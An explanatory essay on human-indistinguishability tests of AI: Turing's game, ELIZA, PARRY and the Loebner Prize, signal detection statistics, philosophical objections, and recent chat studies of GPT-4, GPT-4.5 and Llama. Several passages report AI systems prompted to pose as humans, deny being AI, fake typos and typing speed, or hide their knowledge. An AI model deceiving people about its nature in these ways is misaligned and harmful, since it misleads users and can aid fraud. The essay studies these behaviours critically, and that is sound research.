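# What narrow human-indistinguishability results reveal about AI capabilities and risks

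## How imitation tests work and how to read their scores

In an imitation test, people try to tell the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system from a human's. The output may be a typed conversation, an exam answer, computer code or a voice recording. The person who decides is the judge (or, in a live conversation, the interrogator), and the human or machine that the judge questions is the witness. If a group of judges does not reliably tell the two apart under particular conditions, the AI's output is indistinguishable from human output for those judges under those conditions.

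Most of these tests are narrow in that they cover one kind of material, last a few minutes and use whichever judges the researchers could recruit. A machine that passes one test may fail another if the judges get more time, a human to compare it with, or a reason to be suspicious. The same percentage score can also mean different things, depending on how often judges took machines for people and how often they took people for machines.

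### Turing's game and his prediction

Alan Turing proposed the first such test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to answer. In his game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must say which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The test therefore compared the machine's success rate with a human impersonator's. If men fooled the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine would need to do so in about 30.

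Later in the same paper a man takes the woman's part, and the game becomes what people now call the Turing test, in which a judge must say which of two contestants is the human and which is the machine. In 1952 Turing also suggested a version with a single contestant, human or machine, and a jury in place of the interrogator. He gave few details of it, as *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) recounts.

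In the 1950 paper, Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Many later writers turned this into a pass mark. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports a commonly cited benchmark of 66.7 to 70 per cent. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a study of machines that imitate one particular person, points out that the figure comes from a separate prediction about the year 2000 and is not part of the criterion. Judges who are right 70 per cent of the time can still tell machines from people fairly well. Strict indistinguishability means that judges are right 50 per cent of the time, as *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) observes.

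That work also interprets Turing's "average interrogator" as describing interrogators as a group, which leaves open how any individual performs. A group score of 55 per cent could come from a hundred people who each do slightly better than chance, or from ten experts who never err and ninety people who guess.

### Early tests

For decades the programs that fooled people were crude and owed much of their success to the set-up. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed in 1965, looked for trigger words in the user's sentence and returned a stock reply, or the user's own words with the pronouns swapped. PARRY, written at Stanford University, imitated a paranoid patient. It kept running values for fear, anger and mistrust, raised them when the interviewer's words matched a hostile pattern, and picked its replies from prewritten lists. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts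 of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) reports a test in which eight psychiatrists interviewed both PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without being told that one was a program. Colby and Hilf then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which was the machine. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, as were 32 of the 67 computer scientists who answered the same question.

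Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if the interviewers were judges who knew both psychiatry and computing. The role of a paranoid patient also helped PARRY, because psychiatrists expect evasions and non sequiturs from such patients, so the program's failures of understanding passed for symptoms. Weizenbaum replied with a parody in which a typewriter connected to nothing perfectly simulates a patient who never responds.

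The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, began with rules that protected the programs. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, where Shieber was a referee. Each contestant talked about a single topic, and the judges could not use "trickery or guile". Ten judges spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two humans. Five judges thought the winning program was a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsense was an acceptable answer. When Shieber asked the program's author how to unmask it, the author suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program would repeat it later, but the rules forbade this. Three judges thought a woman who talked about Shakespeare was a computer, at least one of them because no human would know so much.

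### Choices in the design of a test

Most systems tested today are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Without a prompt to do otherwise, such a model tends to write like a helpful assistant and to say that it is an AI if someone asks. Experimenters therefore often add a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular human character, so the score reflects both the model and the prompt. Rahimov and colleagues instructed the model to use occasional typos, hesitation, slang and personal anecdotes, and not to admit that it was an AI.

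The experimenter must also decide what the judge sees. In a two-party test, the judge assesses one partner or item and says whether it is human. In a three-party test, the judge compares a human and an AI and says which is the human. The usual score for a three-party test is the win rate, the share of rounds in which the judge picks the AI as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of about 50 per cent.

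Judges can hold a live conversation or assess fixed material such as transcripts, essays or recordings. In a live conversation, they can follow up on a suspicious answer, but each judge works from different evidence, and some ask questions that reveal little. With fixed material, researchers can show the same items to thousands of people, but the judges cannot probe, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the items.

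Judges may also be warned that some of what they see comes from an AI, in which case they look for signs of it. Unwarned judges have no reason to look, which is closer to most situations outside the laboratory. In the PARRY study, unwarned psychiatrists asked the questions and warned ones read the answers, so the judges who were looking for a machine could not ask their own questions.

Rahimov and colleagues tested the same model, Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B, in two settings. In the simple test, participants chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the enhanced test, they had five minutes and two chat windows, one with the AI and one with a human who was trying to help. They also took a short quiz on the instructions, and a correct identification doubled their pay of 50 cents. Without a persona prompt, 68.3 per cent of judges were right in the simple test and 93.1 per cent in the enhanced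 one. With the prompt, the figures were 43.9 and 71.0 per cent, so the same model with the same prompt could pass or fail depending on the test. The groups had only 29 to 41 people each, and the time, pay, quiz and human helper all changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes mattered most.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The figures from the simple test are also weak because every partner in it was an AI, so a judge who called everybody a machine would have scored 100 per cent. To test whether judges can tell humans from AIs, a researcher also needs their verdicts on humans.

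Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, uses two rates. A hit is AI output that the judge correctly calls AI. A false alarm is human output that the judge wrongly calls AI. The theory supposes that each item leaves the judge with an impression of how machine-like it is. These impressions vary from item to item along a bell curve, and there is one curve for human items and another, of the same width, for AI items. The judge says "AI" whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

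d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means judges cannot tell the sources apart. Response bias is the judge's general leaning towards one answer, which is reflected in where the cut-off lies. A common measure is the criterion, c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. With hits and false alarms defined as above, a positive c means the judge is reluctant to say "AI".

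Take two groups of judges who each see equal numbers of human and AI items.

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Group B | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Both groups are right 60 per cent of the time. Group A doesn't favour either answer. Group B seldom calls anything AI, so it misses most of the machines, but when it does call something AI, it is right three times in four. Group B is better at telling the sources apart, but its accuracy doesn't show this because its cut-off for calling something AI is so high. A headline saying that only 30 per cent of people in group B spotted the AI would be true, but it would make the more sensitive group look weaker.

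In the first Loebner contest, ten judges gave 60 verdicts on programs, of which eight were "human", a hit rate of 87 per cent. Of their 20 verdicts on people, at least three were "computer", a false-alarm rate of about 15 per cent. That makes d′ roughly 2, so the judges as a group were good at telling programs from people, even though half of them judged the winning program to be human.

### Judging side by side

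A judge who can compare a human and an AI directly has an advantage over an equally perceptive judge who sees only one item. With one item, an unbiased judge does best by putting the cut-off midway between the two curves, which gives an expected accuracy of Φ(d′/2). Here Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. With two items, the judge needs no cut-off and picks the more machine-like one as the AI. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2).

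For group A, accuracy would rise from 60 to 64 per cent. Group B would reach 70 per cent, because the comparison also removes its reluctance to say "AI", since one of the two must be an AI. Turing's predicted figure was also 70 per cent, so interrogators who only just meet his prediction can still be as sensitive as group B.

The formula also gives a rough check on Rahimov and colleagues' results. In their simple test, 68.3 per cent of judges recognised the model when it had no persona prompt. If the judges had no leaning towards either answer, that implies about 75 per cent in a side-by-side test, well short of the observed 93.1. With the prompt, 43.9 per cent recognised the model, which implies a side-by-side result slightly below chance, but the observed figure was 71.0. So direct comparison alone does not explain the gap between the two tests. Either the judges in the simple test leaned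 towards "human", which nobody can check without human partners in the test, or the longer chats, the pay and the human helper account for much of it.

When judges reliably pick the AI as the human, they can tell the two apart but have the labels the wrong way round, perhaps because the AI fits their idea of a person better than the actual person does. Rahimov and colleagues argue instead that if judges identify the machine less than half the time, the experimenters have run the test badly, since a machine cannot be more human than a human. Machine judges can also mislabel the two. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-4 had to pick the human answer from pairs of written answers, and its d′ was −1.11. It wrongly treated length as a sign of a human author, when the longer answer was usually written by a language model.

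### When fakes are rare

In most experiments, half of the items are AI output. In ordinary life this share, called the base rate, is often far lower, so a person who suspects that an item is AI is less likely to be right. Suppose that people recognise 70 per cent of fake phone calls and wrongly suspect 30 per cent of genuine ones. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, 70 per cent of the calls they suspect would be fake.

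If only one call in a hundred is fake, then 10,000 calls include 100 fakes, and 70 of those raise an alarm. Of the 9,900 genuine calls, 2,970 also raise an alarm. Only 70 of the 3,040 alarms, about 2 per cent, are for fake calls. The listeners' sensitivity is the same in both cases, at a d′ of about 1.05. For half of the alarms to be right with hits still at 70 per cent, false alarms would have to fall to about 0.7 per cent of genuine calls, which requires a d′ of about 3.

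People who receive mostly genuine calls have good reason not to act on every suspicion. They are likely to need stronger evidence before judging a call fake, which lowers both their hits and their false alarms. The hit rate of warned judges who expect half the items to be fake therefore poorly predicts how many fakes the same people would catch at home. Their d′ is a better guide, if they pay as much attention at home as they did in the experiment.

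Information about how many contestants are human can also distort judges' verdicts. The organisers of the first Loebner contest told the judges that at least two contestants were human, but equipment failures then left exactly two humans. As Shieber notes, a judge who followed the instructions and mistook a human for a computer therefore also had to label a computer as human, which may have added an error or two in the programs' favour.

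### When judges score at chance

Many claims of indistinguishability rest on judges' scores being "not significantly different from chance". This means only that guessing could plausibly have produced the data. Other explanations may fit the data just as well, and usually do in a small study.

Wellyanto and colleagues tested a system that imitated one of the researchers. In one part of the study, that person's acquaintances chose the system over a human impersonator in 7 rounds out of 10. In another, they chose the real person over the system in 13 rounds out of 20. Neither result differs significantly from an even split (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26), but 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 89 per cent. If they had chosen the real person in 130 rounds out of 200, also 65 per cent, chance alone would have been very unlikely to produce that result. Wellyanto and colleagues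 therefore treat both rates as only suggestive.

The PARRY result has the same weakness. With 21 correct answers out of 41, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35.9 to 66.5 per cent, so the psychiatrists' true accuracy could have been close to two in three. If it had been 60 per cent, a survey of that size would have detected the difference from chance less than one time in four. The result is also uncertain because the 59 psychiatrists who never replied may have differed from those who did.

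An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher states in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say 5 percentage points either side of 50 per cent, and claims equality only if the data rule out anything larger. This takes many more judgements. Even if the judges split exactly evenly, the researcher needs about 270 judgements for the usual 90 per cent confidence interval to fit between 45 and 55 per cent. The study needs about 860 to have an 80 per cent chance of showing equality when the true rate is exactly 50 per cent.

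A large sample still does not help if the test is too easy for machines. Experimenters can guard against this by including a machine that competent judges should catch, as some recent chat experiments do with ELIZA. For *Multidimensional Evaluation of a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) built a version of PARRY that produced its stock sentences at random, whatever the interviewer said. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with a patient's, 34 picked out the machine, again no better than guessing. Colby and Hilf concluded that the test was "weak and nonchallenging".

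They also asked other psychiatrists to rate both transcripts in each pair on twelve qualities, without asking them to identify the machine. The ordinary PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on failure to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness, and lower on delusions. Psychiatrists could therefore perceive differences between the transcripts that a single question about which was the machine had not revealed.

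Zhao and colleagues have since named two possible reasons for a chance score. In a failure of encoding, human and machine output overlap so closely that no judge could do better than chance. In a failure of readout, the output contains information that would distinguish them, but the judges don't use it. To tell these apart, the researchers collected answers from people, GPT-4, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to questions about characters in short stories. They kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't rely on mistakes, and showed each of more than 3,800 people one human answer beside one AI answer. Half had to pick the AI's answer and half the human's.

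People reached a d′ of 1.36 against GPT-4 when they looked for the AI and 1.10 when they looked for the human. Against GPT-5, the figures fell to 0.77 and 0.27. Zhao and colleagues leave out the usual division by √2 for side-by-side tests, so their values are about 1.4 times as high as those in the worked examples above. The d′ of 0.27 corresponds to roughly 56 per cent correct, which a study with a few dozen judges would very likely have reported as indistinguishable. With 960 judgements, it was clearly above chance. People did markedly better when asked to pick out the AI's answer from a pair than when asked to pick out the human's, although the two tasks are logically the same.

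GPT-5's answers still differed measurably from human ones. A simple statistical model that used twelve features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, distinguished the two with 92.5 per cent accuracy, down from 98.3 per cent for GPT-4. When GPT-5 acted as the judge, it reached a d′ of about 2. Human judges still relied on length, which had helped identify GPT-4's answers but no longer helped with GPT-5's. They made little use of the denser punctuation and rarer typos that did distinguish GPT-5's answers. When the task was to find the AI's answer, people who often used chatbots relied more on these newer signs and did better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the others were using rules of thumb that had worked for earlier models.

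## What passing such a test could show, in theory

A large study with a proper check on its judges avoids most of the problems with chance-level scores. People still draw very different conclusions from a pass, and each needs its own extra premise.

### Four conclusions from a pass

Suppose an AI chemistry tutor and a human one each chat with judges for five minutes, and the judges cannot tell which is which. The most modest conclusion is that the AI resembles the human tutor on whatever cues the judges used. This assumes only that the judges really tried to tell them apart and would have noticed a clumsy imitation.

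A school can't conclude from a pass that the AI can replace the human in chats of this kind unless everything that matters in the job also affected the judges' verdicts. If the judges went by tone and never checked the chemistry, the AI could pass while teaching errors.

A stronger conclusion is that the AI knows chemistry and can explain it, as tutoring normally requires. This assumes that a system without this ability would be unlikely to give the same replies. Someone with this ability can also handle new questions in new circumstances. Whether the system is conscious is a separate question.

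A bank's security team might instead conclude that the AI could deceive people outside the test. That conclusion holds only if those people are no better than the judges at detecting the AI, and if a deceiver can recreate the conditions in which the AI passed. For harm to result, the deceived people must also do what the deceiver wants.

The conclusion about deception does not depend on the one about ability. A program can fool people with simple tricks without being able to do chemistry. Evidence that judges are gullible therefore makes deception more worrying, even though it weakens the case for ability.

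### Open questions and memorised answers

Turing's case for inferring ability depends on the breadth of the questioning. He held that questions and answers can cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his examples include poetry, addition and chess. He answered the objection that a machine might produce a sonnet without thinking by comparing the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

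In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line. The witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner offers "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A recording of stock answers would soon fail because each question depends on the previous answer.

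This defence works only if judges use their freedom to ask. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute three-party chats to test ELIZA and three language models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, so a pass in such chats is weak evidence of skill at chess or arithmetic.

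The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass a test in which the judge may ask anything and still lack intelligence. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies make sense. The judge types a sentence, and the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three sentences, and so on. Its answers are sensible whatever the judge types, but it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. Block compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other.

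Such a machine would be impossibly large. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test needs a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 conversations. On these figures, the list would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms (roughly 10^80) by the sixth sentence. Shieber (2015) also maintains in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* that no memorising machine can pass the Turing test.

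Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything. He also rejects the idea that a test of unpredictable length would solve the problem. Any finite machine would eventually run out of stored conversation, but no human could pass a test of unlimited length either, because people die.

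Block's argument succeeds against the definition. It is weaker against the claim that a pass is good evidence of ability, since his machine will never exist. His more practical suggestion challenges that claim more strongly. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a program that only had to match them might pass with a modest stock of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. The shorter the test and the narrower its topic, the smaller that stock could be.

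### Questions that draw on a human life

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) objected instead that the test is too hard. He agreed that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but argued that only something that had experienced the world as humans do could pass.

His method uses what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on the unconscious associations that people build over a lifetime. Before the test, the interrogator asks a sample of people to rate, say, "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star and as a name for a teddy bear, or dry leaves as hiding places. She then puts the same questions to both contestants and identifies the human as the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's average. She can also time how quickly they recognise words. People recognise "butter" faster if they have just seen "bread", and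 a machine would have to reproduce countless such effects.

A later paper, *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000), added questions about the body. One asks the contestants to press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and then try to part the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. People find that the ring fingers will not separate. A robot's designer would have no reason to copy this quirk.

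If French is right, failing the test shows very little. He imagines islanders who have seen no flying animal except seagulls, and who certify a machine as able to fly only if its radar track is indistinguishable from a seagull's. Helicopters, jets and bats would all fail. Turing had accepted a version of this point when he allowed that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do.

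In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), the computer scientist Peter Turney replied that a machine could answer French's questions without a body. His program used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to measure how often words appeared near one another. For "Flugly", it counted how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress", "accountant" and "bear". It rated the name 1 out of 10 for a film star, 2 for an accountant in a comedy film and 10 for a teddy bear, the same order as French's own ratings.

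This is weak evidence. The scale automatically set the lowest of the three ratings to 1 and the highest to 10, so only the order and the middle rating could have been wrong. A random order would have matched French's one time in six. The actress rating was based on a single web page. Turney checked the answers with an informal survey, whereas French's procedure calls for a large sample of people.

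Still, the principle has held up better than the experiment. People with bodies write about what they smell, touch and remember, and a machine can learn many of the resulting associations from their text. Today's language models learn from far more text than Turney searched, and the answer to the finger puzzle has been published. French's procedure remains a demanding test, because small differences add up over many questions. But passing it would show only that a machine has human-like associations, which it might have acquired without living a human life.

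### Judges who are easy to fool

According to Jones and Bergen, the objection that human judges are too fallible goes back to the philosopher Keith Gunderson (1964) and to *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), by the AI researchers Hayes and Ford. Hayes and Ford write that when a machine passes, either it is genuinely intelligent or the judge was not clever enough to ask the questions that would have exposed it. To decide between these, the experimenter needs to know which questions those are. That requires a theory of intelligence, which Turing's test was supposed to make unnecessary.

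They illustrate this with Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women used a wider range of colour words than men, distinguishing crimson from scarlet where a man would usually say "red". A judge who knew this could identify a man who didn't. Further research might uncover other differences, so a man who passes today may fail against a better-informed judge. Block notes that judges can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

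The best reply is to measure the judges as well as the machine. Recognizing ELIZA as a machine shows only that the judges were paying attention. Comparing novices with experts gives a better idea of how much of the result is due to the judges' limitations. If the aim is to find out whether the public can be deceived, ordinary judges are the right ones to use, even if they are gullible.

Hayes and Ford also object that the contest rewards acting. In a three-party test, the machine has to persuade the judge that its human rival is the machine, so its builders must produce what they call "an artificial con artist". One Loebner winner mistyped words and then backspaced to correct them at human typing speed. Such tricks are direct evidence that the program can deceive, but they don't indicate how intelligent it is.

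### Narrow tests leave more ways to pass

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that typed conversation covers too little of what people do. In his Total Turing Test, a robot must do everything people can do among real objects and people, and people must be unable to tell its behavior from a human's. One of his reasons is that words need a connection to things. Someone who tried to learn a language from a dictionary alone would go endlessly from one unknown word to another.

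French replied that the wider test is unnecessary, because typed questions already reveal differences between bodies. Harnad doubted that a machine could pass the typed test without a robot's abilities. Turney's result counts against both views, at least for experiences people have already written about.

Harnad's other argument applies to every narrow test and does not depend on robots. There are always more ways to produce a fragment of what a system does than to produce all of it. A physicist who had to explain only some motions of some objects could invent any number of wrong laws that fitted, but most of them would fail when applied to anything else. In the same way, each further thing a machine must do rules out some of the ways of passing without the ability. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, therefore puts models of isolated abilities, such as chess, at a "toy" level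 below the real tests. He regards even the typed test as lifelong, so no machine could pass it in one evening or at a Loebner contest. He adds that no test, however long, can prove that a system has a mind.

People often rely on narrow tests, such as school exams and driving tests. These work because human abilities tend to occur together. A student who answers ten varied chemistry questions, for example, can usually answer an eleventh. Machines learn differently, so researchers have to check whether the same abilities occur together in them. But a school that wants an AI only for short chats about chemistry may not need it to have all the related abilities. A narrow test is enough for that decision if it matches the job and someone also checks the answers.

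### How the conditions push the score

A test condition inflates an AI's score if it helps the AI pass without making it more capable. It deflates the score if it reveals that it is an AI for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Some conditions lower the score only because they make the test more thorough, which doesn't count as deflation. The table gives the expected direction of each effect, all else being equal.

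| Condition | Raises the AI's score | Lowers the AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes or a single item | Long or repeated contact |
| Topic | One topic, or small talk | Any topic the judge likes |
| Channel | Text only | Live voice, video or physical tasks |
| Judge's skill | Untrained judges | Experts in the subject or in AI |
| Familiarity | Strangers with little in common | Shared background, or experience with current AI |
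| Suspicion | No warning | A warning, or a reward for being right |
| Prompt | The best of several | No persona prompt |
| Human comparison | A bored, terse or untypical human | A human who tries to help the judge |

A text channel can hide a model's speed as well as its appearance. Jones and Bergen delayed each AI message by about 0.3 seconds per character, plus time for reading and a random pause for thought, so the models' speed did not give them away. Delays like these would also hide the reaction times that French wanted to measure.

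Familiarity with AI helps judges only if it is up to date, and the length rule they applied to GPT-5's answers was not. Shared background can help too. Student judges at the University of California San Diego did slightly better than an online sample, and the university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this may be because they could ask each other about campus life.

Suspicion matters most in two-party tests, where it can make a judge more likely to answer "machine" without making the judge better at telling machines from humans. In a three-party test, a warning can help the judge only by making them more attentive.

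Choosing the best of several prompts can inflate a score in two ways. The first is by chance. If five prompts all have a true win rate of 50 per cent and a researcher tries each in 50 rounds, the best of the five will score about 58 per cent on average. Jones and Bergen avoided this by choosing their persona prompt in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, then testing it on new participants. The second is that the score reflects a carefully chosen prompt rather than ordinary use. This still applies to their result, and an ordinary user who opens a chatbot without such a prompt would see less convincing behaviour.

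Fraudsters, like researchers, can search for a good prompt, so the best-case result is the relevant one for judging the risk of deception. For judging the model's own ability, it matters that people supplied part of the strategy. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that takes. Jones and Bergen see no real difference between model and prompt here, since developers could train a model to behave this way without instructions. That is a fair reply about future systems, but the system they tested was given instructions.

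The human in the comparison affects the score just as directly. If human witnesses give one-word answers to finish quickly and collect their fee, the AI's win rate rises even though its messages are no better. An unusually well-informed human has the same effect, as when Loebner Prize judges took a Shakespeare enthusiast for a computer.

An AI can also fail by knowing too much. Turing foresaw that an interrogator might unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, and he expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer off by 100. In Jones and Bergen's chats, judges who chose a witness as human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. One explained that the witness did not know something any AI should know.

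A system can score low on such a test because it is better than people at the task. To raise its score, developers may have to train it to hide its knowledge, which makes it more convincing as a human without making it better at the task. If two versions of a model have the same knowledge but only one hides it, the difference between their scores measures concealment.

### How evidence adds up over a chat

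The effect of time is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that each message from a witness gives the judge a little evidence, worth a d′ of 0.2, and that the judge weighs all of it correctly. If the messages are independent, the average difference between the human and the AI grows in proportion to the number of messages, n, while the random variation grows only with its square root. After n messages from each witness, total sensitivity is therefore:

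d′ = 0.2 × √n

In a three-party test, the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). That probability is about 56 per cent after one message from each witness, about 65 per cent after 8 messages each (d′ = 0.57) and 92 per cent after 100 (d′ = 2).

The games in Jones and Bergen's experiment had a median length of eight messages. At that length, the imaginary AI would win about 35 per cent of the time and would satisfy Turing's 70 per cent prediction. With 100 messages, it would win 8 per cent of the time, even though the quality of its writing would be the same.

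Independence is a strong assumption, and real chats may break it. Some people write stiffly from beginning to end, so a judge who has misread one of their messages is likely to misread the next for the same reason. Suppose that the judge's impressions of any two messages from the same witness have a correlation of 0.1. Then the formula becomes:

d′ = 0.2 × √(n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)))

The judge is now right 62 per cent of the time after 8 messages and only 67 per cent after 100, and further messages add less than one percentage point. Real judges may do worse if they forget earlier messages or lose concentration. They may also do better, because a judge who notices something odd can ask about it next, and one good question may reveal more than dozens of routine ones. Extra time helps only if it brings new evidence, and some models still passed as human in the San Diego group's 15-minute version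 of the test.

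## Live text chats with strangers

Since 2023, several research groups have put language models into live text chats with strangers who knew their partner might be a machine. Unlike the acquaintances who judged Wellyanto and colleagues' imitation of one researcher, these judges had no shared past to ask about. They had to rely on their general idea of how people write online, which often misled them.

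### Two-minute games

In 2023 the company AI21 Labs put a guessing game online, and more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month. A player chatted with one partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023, *Human or Not?*). Each side usually sent four or five messages of at most 100 characters. The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4 and AI21's Jurassic-2. The developers gave each bot a name, a job, a home town and a personality, supplied some of them with local news and weather, and delayed their replies to match human typing. Some bots left the chat when a player offended them.

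Players were right in 68 per cent of games overall, but in only 60 per cent of those with a bot. The second figure, which Jannai and colleagues describe as not much higher than chance, understates how well players could tell bots from humans, because they leaned towards answering "human". They took only 27 per cent of their human partners for bots. Together, the 60 and 27 per cent rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.87. Judges with that sensitivity would pick out the human about 73 per cent of the time when comparing a human and a bot side by side.

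The players might have done even better if many of their human partners had not pretended to be bots for fun. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages.

The game was large enough to show which kinds of talk were associated with which guesses. The d′ values below are calculated from the two percentages in each row.

| What the player did | Bots recognised | Humans recognised | d′ |
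|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 60% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Was very polite | 52.2% | 80.9% | 0.93 |
| Talked about social media trends | 55.4% | 79.7% | 0.97 |
| Asked for things chatbots usually refuse | 64.9% | 74.8% | 1.05 |
| Was rude or vulgar | 63.6% | 76.2% | 1.06 |

Players who were polite or talked about trends differed from others mainly in guessing "human" more often, whether their partner was a person or an AI. Players who were rude or made forbidden requests were better at identifying both people and AIs. The differences are modest, and players chose their own approach, so the better guessers may simply have preferred certain questions.

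In 26,000 chats with bots in which somebody remarked on spelling, players recognised the bot only 54.7 per cent of the time. They probably took spelling mistakes as a sign that they were talking to a human, but the developers had instructed some bots to make them.

### GPT-4 one to one

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run a longer series of live tests, starting with a public one online. In that test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges called GPT-4 with its best prompt human in 49.7 per cent of games. They called real people human in 66 per cent, ELIZA in 22 per cent and the older model GPT-3.5 in 20 per cent.

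Jones and Bergen then adapted the best prompt for a controlled experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). They instructed the model to play a terse young person who used slang, misspelt some words and didn't take the game very seriously. They recruited 500 online workers, some to serve as human witnesses and the rest as judges, who each questioned one witness, human or machine, for five minutes. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent and ELIZA in 22 per cent. They called real people human in 67 per cent.

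Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its score was not significantly below 50 per cent while ELIZA's was. But in a two-party test the score depends on how readily judges answer "human" to anyone, so 50 per cent is not a neutral threshold. In their study, about three quarters of the judges chatted with a machine, yet roughly half of all verdicts were "human".

It is fairer to compare GPT-4's score of 54 per cent with the 67 per cent for real people. Judges could tell the two apart, as the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.017). The difference corresponds to a d′ of 0.34, or about 59 per cent correct in a side-by-side test. The estimate for GPT-4 was imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 44 to 63 per cent.

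The title therefore claimed too much. A single judge had little chance of identifying GPT-4, but the judges as a group did slightly better than guessing. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) kept the title for the published version but wrote in the abstract that the result was a pass "on some interpretations". They also added a replication in which students judged GPT-4o to be human in 77 per cent of games and real people to be human in 71 per cent, which gives no sign that the students could recognise the machine.

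### GPT-4.5 and Llama against real people

A judge's general leaning towards "human" no longer matters in a three-party test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that judges in such tests picked out older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen's own three-party experiment, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, had a very different outcome.

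They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who earned course credit, and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge typed to both witnesses in a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose the human. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages. These are the win rates:

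| System | Persona prompt | All judges | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won well over half its games in both groups. The data are consistent with a true win rate of about 67 to 78 per cent, so luck can't explain the result. Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was not indistinguishable from people, because judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

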